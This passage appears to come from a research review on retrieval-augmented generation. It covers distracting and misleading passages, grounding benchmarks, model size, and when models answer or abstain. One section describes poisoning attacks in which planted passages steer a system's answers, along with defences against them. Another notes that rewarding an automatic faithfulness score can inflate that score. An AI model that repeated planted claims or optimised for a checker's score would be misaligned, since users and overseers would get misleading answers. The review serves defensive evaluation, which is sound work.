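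Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and then examined the models' replies. The original prompt included instructions to answer in at most five tokens and to reply "NO-RES" if the model found no answer, and it lacked the chat format that some of the models were trained on. The software also cut every reply off at 15 tokens. Many wrong answers were truncated sentences, refusals or malformed text. In several set-ups these failures were more common when the prompt contained only the gold passage, so adding random text appeared to help. Llama 3 had the largest apparent gain. It scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone, because most of its replies were placeholder text such as rows of underscores, and 68.7% with 12 random passages added.

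The researchers then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the restrictive instructions. All five models they tested now scored between 81% and 87% with the gold passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered each score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a second wording of the prompt, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from random passages, but the other four models did not.

This is strong evidence against a general benefit from random passages, but Mazuryk and colleagues did not use the better prompts to retest MPT or the mix of random and retrieved passages. Accuracy in both original tests was around 30% or lower, so the same output failures may well explain the gains there. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark for document understanding, still repeats the claim that some off-topic documents can help. The harm from distracting passages has held up much better, since Amiraz and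 colleagues found it with newer models and a different prompt.

### Better retrievers return more distracting passages

A retriever ranks an irrelevant passage near the top only if the passage resembles a relevant one, and that resemblance can also mislead the generator. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker raised the average distraction score of the irrelevant passages in the top five.

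*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared BM25 keyword search and the embedding model BGE, each with and without a reranker. The retrievers that found relevant passages more often also returned more distracting ones. With embedding search, the top ten results contained at least one highly distracting passage for over 60% of questions.

The paper concludes that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy for more than 60% of questions, but the score can't establish that. A high score means that a model given only the passage would probably try to answer from it, not that the model answered wrongly when the right passage was also in the prompt.

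Stronger retrieval still produced better answers overall. With the top five passages in ranked order, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51.2% of questions correctly using BM25, 59.3% using BM25 with the reranker, 68.0% using BGE and 68.5% using BGE with the reranker. The reranker added only 0.5 points to BGE in this order, but it added 2.3 points when the researchers reversed the order so that the best passage came last, next to the question. The small gain in ranked order therefore may not mean that extra distraction cancelled the reranker's benefit.

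However, rearranging passages does not reliably solve the problem. In controlled tests, the generator made more use of passages at the beginning and end of the list, and moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by up to five points. In real search results, relevant and distracting passages both tend to rank high, so a rule that moves relevant passages to the beginning or end often moves distracting ones there too. None of the orderings that Cuconasu and colleagues tried did significantly better than random shuffling.

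Training the generator works better, but it mainly improves correctness rather than grounding. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions paired with highly distracting passages. When the prompt contained no relevant passage, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When a relevant passage was present, it scored 59.8%, slightly below the 62.4% from ordinary training. The largest gain therefore came on questions the passages couldn't answer. The model must have answered most of those from memory, so the additional correct answers were mostly ungrounded.

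### What embedding models prefer to the answer

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, investigated why embedding models rank unhelpful passages so high. They used Wikipedia articles in which people had marked the sentence stating each fact, then built pairs of texts that differed in one respect. For each pair, they compared the two texts' similarity to the question. The tests below used texts that both contained the answer:

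| Preference | Text that scored higher | Text that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Early mentions | The answer sentence at the beginning | The same sentence at the end |
| Literal matches | The name exactly as in the question | Another name for the same person or thing |
| Repetition | Extra sentences that repeat the name | Extra sentences that don't |

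The paired t-statistic for each preference is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 questions per test, a value above about 2 is statistically significant. The embedding model Dragon+ had a value of 16.6 for preferring passages that match a short name in the question exactly over passages that use its longer form. This preference is very consistent, but not necessarily large enough to change the ranking.

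A further test combined several of these preferences by pairing two texts. One was short and repeated the subject's name but lacked the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Eight retrievers ranked the text with the answer higher in 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs.

These figures show a worst case, not how often search usually fails. In one pair, the sentence naming a video game's publisher sat between sentences about a Nigerian town, and few real passages mix subjects like this. Dinzinger and colleagues found a similar collapse when they padded passages with random text, but a much milder decline when the padding was on a related subject. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 actual retrieval errors and linked 55% to long documents, 18% to literal matching and only 3% to the position of the answer.

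They also tested how these preferences affect answers. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when given the text with the answer. When given the short text without the answer, it did slightly worse than with no document. The paper's headline result, a 34% drop compared with no document, comes from a version of the short text that also stated a false answer. The retrievers' preferences thus removed the benefit of retrieval, and the false answer caused the further drop.

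### Misleading material in a real collection

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a collection whose misleading documents had not been planted for the experiment. They took 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with true-or-false verdicts based on ratings by the fact-checker PolitiFact, and collected 16,331 Reddit documents about the claims. GPT-4 then judged each claim from one document alone, and the document was labelled misleading if the verdict was wrong. About 11% of the documents were misleading, 16% were supporting and the rest were unrelated.

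The researchers then searched the whole collection with an OpenAI embedding model. They report that the system retrieved a misleading document for 21.3% of claims when it retrieved one document per claim, and at least one for 44.8% when it retrieved five. Only 29.8% of claims had a document labelled misleading for that claim, so the second figure must either include documents labelled misleading for other claims or leave some claims out of the total. In either case, retrieving more documents increased exposure to misleading ones.

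The table shows how often each model's verdict matched PolitiFact's. In the last column, the models received only misleading documents:

| Model | No retrieval | One document | Five documents | Misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
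| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models were less accurate with retrieval than without it, even though the prompts warned that the documents might be wrong. But four were more accurate with five documents than with one, perhaps because the extra documents also included more supporting evidence.

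The scores in the last column are low partly because the researchers selected those documents for having misled GPT-4. But models from other companies also scored below 50%, so a weakness specific to GPT-4 doesn't fully explain the results.

The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, because Reddit discussions are a poor source for checking political claims and the models may have seen many of PolitiFact's verdicts in training. Retrieval can help far more when the collection is reliable and the model doesn't already know the answer. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may resist misleading documents better.

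Checking documents for relevance is not enough to filter out misleading ones, because a misleading document can be entirely relevant. Zeng and colleagues tested Corrective RAG, which scores retrieved documents for relevance and searches the web when the scores are low. Llama 2's accuracy was 50.6% without retrieval and 37.2% with this method. The web searches often added further noise.

People seemed to cope better than models with the same documents. In a test on 64 claims, two non-experts became more accurate when they saw the documents, and two people with expertise in related fields stayed about as accurate. Four people are too few to measure the gap between people and models.

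### Planted passages and defences

Anyone who can add text to a collection, or publish it where a system searches, could plant a false passage. The attack works only if the retriever selects the passage and the generator then repeats its claim. A few planted passages can be enough for the attack to succeed, even in a collection of millions.

Published success rates for attacks vary widely with the test conditions. In one test in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), an attack on an embedding model succeeded 90% of the time without a defence. Defences applied during retrieval cut that to 2% or less and preserved the quality of ordinary searches. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers seven defences and 13 attacks, which worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that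 earlier attacks were far less effective once the system split documents into passages and reranked them, as many real systems do. A success rate measured on a simple test system may therefore overstate the danger to a deployed one, although attackers can adapt to the system they target.

No single filter is likely to be enough. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found simple filters insufficient against its attack and got the best protection from combining defences at the retrieval and generation stages. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) instead traces an answer back to the text that influenced it, a practical use of causal attribution.

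A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that users get correct answers. If a defence makes the system abstain or give a different wrong answer, the attack has failed, but an employee who asked how much leave she can carry over still doesn't know. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examines what researchers miss when they evaluate defences by attack success rate. Developers should therefore also measure how many answers remain correct during an attack, and how many questions the defence causes the system to get wrong when there is no attack.

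A company can also limit who can add documents to its assistant's collection. This isn't possible for a system that searches the open web, because the developer doesn't control the sources.

### When better grounding makes answers worse

Like the outdated "ten days", the answer "thirty days" is fully grounded if the assistant takes it from the planted page and cites that page. A generator that ignored the page and gave the correct answer from memory would get a lower support score.

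A simple model shows when closer reliance on the passages helps. Let g be the share of answers that the generator takes from the passages, s the share of those answers that are true, and m the share of its answers from memory that are true. Then:

accuracy = g × s + (1 − g) × m

Suppose that memory is right 70% of the time:

| Share of passage-based answers that are true | Accuracy when g = 0.5 | Accuracy when g = 0.9 |
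|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 60% | 65.0% | 61.0% |

Relying more on the passages, by raising g from 0.5 to 0.9, adds 10 points when the sources are good and subtracts 4 when they are poor. In general, raising g helps only if s is greater than m. It also makes source quality matter more. The drop from good to poor sources is 17.5 points when g is 0.5 and 31.5 points when g is 0.9. In the Reddit results, the sources seem to have been less reliable than the models' memory.

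In the model, a generator relies equally on true and false passages, but a real generator's reliance can depend on whether a passage contradicts what it learned in training. For private documents, m is often close to zero because the generator never saw them in training. Relying on the passages is then usually the better choice, and accuracy depends almost entirely on whether they are true. The company in the example would probably prevent more wrong answers by deleting the 2023 handbook than by buying a generator that follows its passages more faithfully.

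## Comparisons of model sizes when the needed evidence is present

A buyer might expect a larger or newer generator to stay closer to its source document, whatever the document says. To test this, researchers give each model a document that contains the answer and nothing that contradicts it, then count the claims in the model's response that the document doesn't support. Because every model receives the evidence it needs, poor retrieval can't explain the unsupported claims.

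Comparisons of model sizes often mix differences in size, training and reasoning. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Newer models are also trained on different data and with different goals, and some reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering. If this year's large reasoning model beats last year's small model without reasoning, any of the three differences could be the cause.

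The cleanest test of model size compares models from one family released together. The cleanest test of newer training compares successive versions of the same product, and that of reasoning compares one model with reasoning switched on and off. Even these tests are imperfect. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their main models, so outsiders infer from GPT-5 mini's name and price that it is smaller than GPT-5.

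### Tests that favour larger models

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, assembled a benchmark called GroundBench from five collections of questions that need paragraph-length answers. They selected the material so that the documents contain enough to answer each question. The checker MiniCheck then scored each statement for support:

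| Generator | Average support score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% |

The paper reports a gap of 23.28 percentage points between the two Llama models. They belong to the same family, came out together, and are not reasoning models, so size is the obvious explanation.

The 8B model's score looks too low to be explained by its size alone. On two of the five collections, its answers also shared less than half as much wording with the reference answers as the 70B model's did. Mistral NeMo, which is only 50% larger than the 8B model, did not show a similar drop. All the models generated text with some randomness, which may have hurt the 8B model more than the others, and some of its replies may not have been proper answers.

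*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark for public administration, tested many more models, 39 in total, on questions with supplied context, from short Wikipedia extracts to full legal texts. GPT-4o mini estimated the share of claims in each answer that the context supported.

| Size | Models | Mean faithfulness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 billion parameters | 8 | 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
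| 20 to 70 billion | 9 | 0.76 | not given |
| Up to 20 billion | 22 | 0.61 | 0.20 to 0.81 |

The large models were consistently good at grounding their answers, while the small ones ranged from very poor to as good as the large ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best small model, at 0.81, and SmolLM2 1.7B was the worst, at 0.20.

The models' age probably explains some of the difference in means. Nine of the models could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, and these were mostly smaller and older. They did worse overall even on short passages that fitted easily, so the limit can't be the whole reason.

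The judge was also very literal, marking down paraphrases and logical inferences even when the context supported them. On the legal texts, the prompt told models to make the law understandable to citizens, which encourages paraphrasing. Mean faithfulness was 0.54 on those texts, compared with 0.76 on each of the other two sets. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first of 39 models on factual correctness but 17th on faithfulness. Dalerci and colleagues treat the faithfulness scores as a coarse indicator, which seems right.

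Size may matter more in unfamiliar languages. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested how faithfully models turn structured data into text. Larger models were generally more faithful. Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, was the hardest language tested, especially for smaller models.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is often cited for the effect of model size, but it does not specifically measure how models perform when the needed evidence is present. It tested models on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and code, with two follow-up questions each. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims, except in the coding tasks. The average "hallucination" rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. It also fell with size among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, from 79.5% for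 the smallest to 60.0% for the largest.

These models had no documents or web search, so they were citing from memory. The results show that larger models remember sources better, but they are little evidence of how these models treat a passage in the prompt. Fan and colleagues gave search to only two models, both flagships, with rates of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

On research questions, search reduced the rate of citations to wrong or non-existent papers to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and 7.0% for Opus 4.5. But the cited source still didn't support the claim in 51.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus 4.5. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they often hadn't read the paper they cited.

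### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known evidence against a simple relationship between model size and hallucination comes from Vectara, which relaunched its "hallucination leaderboard" in late 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and technology. Vectara instructs the models to use only the passage, adding "Do not infer", and to keep each summary within a fifth of the article's length. Its own scoring model then rates each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary rated below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

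At the launch, Google's small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Google's new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1, all of which can reason before answering, were above 10%. DeepSeek-V3.2 is about the same size as DeepSeek-R1 but did nearly as well as Flash-Lite, so size can't explain the difference between the two DeepSeek models.

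With so many articles, neither chance nor refusals can explain a gap of 10 points. The rate leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, but Flash-Lite summarised at least 95% of all the articles. Even if it had failed on the rest, its rate would have been about 8%.

Summary length is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, though it could explain part of it, since one unsupported claim can be enough to fail a summary. If every claim from either model were equally likely to be unsupported, independently of the others, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need about 4.4 times as many claims as the other model's to fail 13.6% of the time rather than 3.3%. That is a large difference for two models under the same length limit.

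Added inference is a better candidate. Suppose an article contains the two current handbook rules on carrying over leave and giving notice. A summary might say that staff must give two weeks' notice before taking days they have carried over. Neither rule states this, but it follows from the two together. A reasoning model may draw such conclusions more often. Doing so breaks the instructions in Vectara's prompt, but a reader who checked the source would find the claim supported.

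The scorer could also be wrong more often about some models than others. Vectara flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% were wrongly flagged. If Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro made equally many real errors, and the scorer caught them equally well, then at least 10% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries must have been wrongly flagged. This could happen if one model copied sentences almost word for word and the other rephrased them. Vectara sells both the scorer and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so an independent check in which people read the flagged summaries would be more useful than another run of the same scorer.

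*Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public-health questions, shows how much the definition of faithfulness matters. Even its best model passed the faithfulness test on only 64% of answers. The main fault was including guidance from the retrieved passages that the question didn't call for. Such an answer may be too long, but the passages can still support every claim in it.

Fan and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by switching it on and off, though again without documents. Turning it on lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3.2. More reasoning didn't always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Reasoning therefore doesn't make models less reliable in general, which fits the idea that Vectara's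 test specifically penalises inference.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding tests a similar ability with different judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, published in December 2025. People wrote the requests, each about a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model must answer using only that document. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge every response, and the model's score is the average of the two pass rates. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or evades the request.

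The same leaderboard has a separate test of factual questions that models answer from memory, which makes it possible to compare the two abilities:

| What changed | Models | Grounding | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-5 mini → GPT-5 | 58.3% → 69.6% | 16.0% → 55.8% |
| Size | Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% → 74.2% | 30.7% → 63.2% |
| Size | Grok 4 Fast → Grok 4 | 43.1% → 54.7% | 15.8% → 58.6% |
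| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% → 69.0% | 63.2% → 76.4% |
| Version | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 69.6% → 50.0% | 55.8% → 43.2% |
| Version | Claude Opus 4.1 → Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.8% → 62.1% | 33.2% → 30.6% |

In all three size comparisons, the model presumed to be larger grounded better. Newer versions sometimes grounded better than their predecessors and sometimes worse. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than its predecessor on recall from memory but lower on grounding, so improving one ability doesn't guarantee improving the other. GPT-5.1's grounding score fell by almost 20 points. A change in how much the model reasons by default could have caused the drop as easily as a change in training.

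Size seems to have improved memory much more than grounding, but the judges' errors make the differences in grounding between model sizes look smaller than they are. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 320 responses. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly flagged 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 42 of the 252 grounded ones. GPT-5 correctly flagged 46 and wrongly flagged 69.

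With those error rates, a perfectly grounded model would score about 78% and a completely ungrounded one about 42%. A true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as a gap of less than 4. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, which is below the 42% minimum, so the error rates must differ between models unless o3 lost many marks for evading requests.

Gemini 3 Pro was no advance in grounding on either FACTS or Vectara's list. GPT-5 did well on FACTS, where it came third of 15 models, but poorly on Vectara's list, where its hallucination rate was above 10%. Its better result on FACTS could be because FACTS doesn't forbid inference or because GPT-5 was also one of the judges. All these models have since had successors, so the scores are no guide to which model to buy in late 2026.

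### Small models with the right passage

Two 2026 studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about small models. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters failed to extract the answer 85% to 100% of the time, even when the passage contained it. Usually they ignored the passage. The paper suggests that models need substantially more than 7 billion parameters to use retrieved text reliably.

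In Amiraz and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B both answered more than 80% of questions correctly when given only the right passage. The larger model, more than 20 times the size of the smaller one, had no advantage in giving short answers to Wikipedia questions. Failure rates as high as 85% with the needed evidence present therefore can't hold in general, and more likely reflect the prompts, the scoring or an unusually hard selection of questions.

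*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on a local device. Its developers gave each generator the right passages and collected 2,989 answers for each combination of model and prompt. One judge model flagged unsupported claims, and GPT-5 checked the flagged claims. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4, compressed to fit the device, did about as well as a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose error rate was between 0.97% and 3.71% depending on the prompt.

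Gemma 3n, an earlier Google model for small devices, made about twice as many unsupported claims as Gemma 4 with every prompt. Asking for more clinical detail raised the rate by 0.9 points for Gemma 4 and 0.5 for Gemma 3n. In this setting, the choice between two small models mattered more than the prompt, and a model about 100 times larger offered little or no improvement. However, the passages were short and well chosen, and a small model might fall behind on a long legal text. In *MÖVE*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 ranked first on short administrative passages but 20th on full laws, and its faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.63.

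### Training a model to ground its answers

If size were the main cause of good grounding, training a small model to ground its answers shouldn't close much of the gap with larger models. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2, a model family from 2023. Their method, RHIO, is based on attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Some of them, called retrieval heads, mainly copy information from the supplied text. Disabling these made answers less faithful, while disabling other heads at random made no significant difference.

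The researchers used this to produce realistic bad answers. They disabled 100 retrieval heads, collected the resulting answers, and trained the model on both good and bad ones, each with a marker showing which kind it was. When the model answers a real question, it scores every possible next word twice, once after each marker, and combines the scores:

final score = 1.2 × (score after the "faithful" marker) − 0.2 × (score after the "unfaithful" marker)

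Suppose the assistant has written "You may carry over up to" with the current rule in its prompt. After the faithful marker, "five" scores 4.0 and "ten" scores 3.5. After the unfaithful marker, "five" scores 2.0 and "ten" scores 4.0. The final scores are 4.4 for "five" and 3.4 for "ten", so the correct word's lead doubles from 0.5 to 1.0.

The results on GroundBench separate the effect of training from that of size unusually well:

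| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers only | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| Good and bad answers | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Full RHIO, with combined scores | 82.4% | 83.8% |

Nearly doubling the number of parameters added 1.4 points, with either ordinary training or full RHIO. Replacing ordinary training with RHIO added 9.4 points at both sizes. Even with ordinary training, Llama 2 7B scored about 20 points higher than the newer and slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B, which had no special training for the task.

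RHIO's 7B model ties with GPT-4o, which scored 82.3%, and its 13B model has a small lead, though the paper says that RHIO outperforms GPT-4o. When people checked a sample of answers, they found full support for 87.5% of the 13B model's answers and 86.5% of GPT-4o's, a difference too small to separate the two. They also rated GPT-4o's answers as more complete, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the 13B model, and a model can avoid unsupported claims partly by saying less.

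Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, has produced even higher scores on questions about tables. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six small models to cite the table cells behind each step of their reasoning. They first showed the models 1,000 worked examples, then rewarded correct answers, valid citations and steps that an entailment model judged to follow from the cited cells.

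| Model | Faithfulness after examples only | Faithfulness after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.149 | 0.847 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.213 | 0.946 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.269 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.972 |

These scores are probably too high, because the same entailment model gave the rewards and measured the result. Optimising for an automatic score can raise that score more than it raises human ratings, as in Gao and colleagues' citation experiments. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy point out that faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.03 when they removed the faithfulness reward. The reward clearly had a strong effect, but the same fall would occur if it had only taught the model to get high scores from the entailment model, without making its answers more faithful. They acknowledge that a human evaluation is still needed.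 Answer quality rose less, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Better grounding can also come with less correct answers. In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for matching reference answers. Its faithfulness score rose from 0.639 to 0.681, while its correctness score fell from 0.636 to 0.541.

### How far size is a cause

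Model size seems to have an effect of its own. Larger models in the same family usually ground better. The RSAT models all had the same kind of training, yet the 1B Llama scored only half as high as the 8B one. The effect is strongest among very small models and shrinks as size increases. Qwen's score rose by 0.099 between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but by only 0.031 between 3 and 7 billion, though by 3 billion it had little room left to improve.

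The minimum workable size depends on the model family. Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters did better than Llama with 3 billion, so something in their earlier training mattered more than a doubling in size. Above a few billion parameters, a developer whose passages reliably contain the answer will probably gain more from a model trained to stick to its sources than from a larger one. The most likely exceptions are long documents and less common languages, where a larger model may be worth the cost.

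## Experiments in which the evidence is missing or contradicts what the model remembers

A generator often receives passages that don't contain the answer or that contradict what it learned in training. If the leave assistant receives only the booking passage, it should abstain. If it receives a new handbook that allows eight days of carry-over, while most policies in its training data allow five, it should normally answer "eight". A generator that answers "five" from memory fails in both cases, but one that has learned to abstain when the answer is missing may still fail when a passage contradicts what it remembers. Researchers therefore need to test the two abilities separately.

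### When the passages don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the old handbook passage alone is sufficient for the leave question. The booking passage is insufficient, however closely it resembles the question. The old and current passages together are also insufficient if nothing in the text shows which one is in force.

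This label depends only on the question and the passages, so a system can assign it without the reference answer. To test automatic labelling, people labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. An entailment model matched only 83%, even though it also received the reference answer.

The table shows how five generators answered these questions, 63 of which had sufficient context and 52 of which didn't:

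| Generator | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
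| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The three flagship models did best when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave twice as many wrong answers as the smaller, cheaper Flash, which abstained more. But the difference was only 11 questions, and GPT-4o made fewer errors than either, so the table doesn't show that larger models are generally worse at abstaining.

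On three standard question sets, models answered many questions correctly without sufficient context. GPT-4o did so for 44% to 61% of them. Some answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the passages supplied one step of the reasoning and the model completed the rest. Most of these correct answers were not grounded in the passages.

Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and on 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of that fall is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. More worryingly, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and to 66.1% when the passages were insufficient. However, the second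 figure covers only the questions with insufficient passages, and those questions are probably harder than average, so the passages may not account for the whole rise.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A system could simply abstain whenever the context is insufficient, but it would lose the correct answers that models give anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the generator's confidence in its own answer. They obtain the confidence by asking the generator for a probability or, with open models, by sampling 20 answers and asking the model repeatedly whether each is right. A logistic regression then estimates the risk of error:

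log-odds of a wrong answer = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × sufficiency

Sufficiency is either 1 or 0. The system abstains when the estimated risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. A system that answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right has 70% coverage and 80% selective accuracy.

Using the sufficiency label with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 5% at about 70% coverage. Gemma gained more than 10% on the same questions at the strictest thresholds. On MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions, Gemma gained nothing, and the regression gave the label no weight.

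The method improves correctness but not necessarily grounding. A confident answer from memory can pass the threshold even when the passages don't support it, and under Butler and Butler's rule for legal questions, that answer would still count as an error. A system can also search again instead of abstaining. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a later product that searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers.

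Training a model to abstain proved harder. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases with insufficient context. Abstentions fell from 9.2% to 2.0%, and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. Only 44% of the questions in the set they sampled from had sufficient context, so roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 did not. About 720 of those kept their original answers, which may have taught the model to answer without enough evidence.

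### The same question with and without its evidence

If some questions have sufficient context and others don't, differences in the model's answers could come from the passages or from the difficulty of the questions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. In their benchmark, PFaithBench, they ask each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that doesn't. For the leave question, the altered passage might read "Staff may carry over a limited number of days of unused annual leave."

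For questions that need several facts, the researchers replaced one of the facts with an irrelevant one. For the rest, a language model removed or blurred the key detail, and two postgraduate students checked the result. The prompt told each generator to answer only from the passage, or to say that it didn't know. Across 3,344 pairs, the benchmark measures:

- **Over-answering:** the share of questions that the model answers with the altered passage.
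- **Over-abstention:** the share on which it abstains with the original passage.
- **Leakage:** the share for which it gives the reference answer with the altered passage.
- **Strict accuracy:** the share for which it answers correctly with the original passage and abstains with the altered one.

Strict accuracy, the share of questions a model handles correctly with both the original and the altered passage, can be much lower than its score on either passage alone. Llama 3.1 70B answered 71% of questions correctly with the original passage and abstained on 71% with the altered one, but it did both on only 50%.

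The researchers tested 27 models, 12 of them with reasoning both off and on. These are some of the averages:

| Generator | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.2% | 9.8% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4% | 26.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.8% | 8.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 56.4% | 4.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
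| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.4% | 5.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning | 53.5% | 3.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

Over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39 set-ups. GPT-5.2's ungrounded answers in Legal RAG Bench fit this pattern. They were more frequent when weaker embedders missed the labelled passage.

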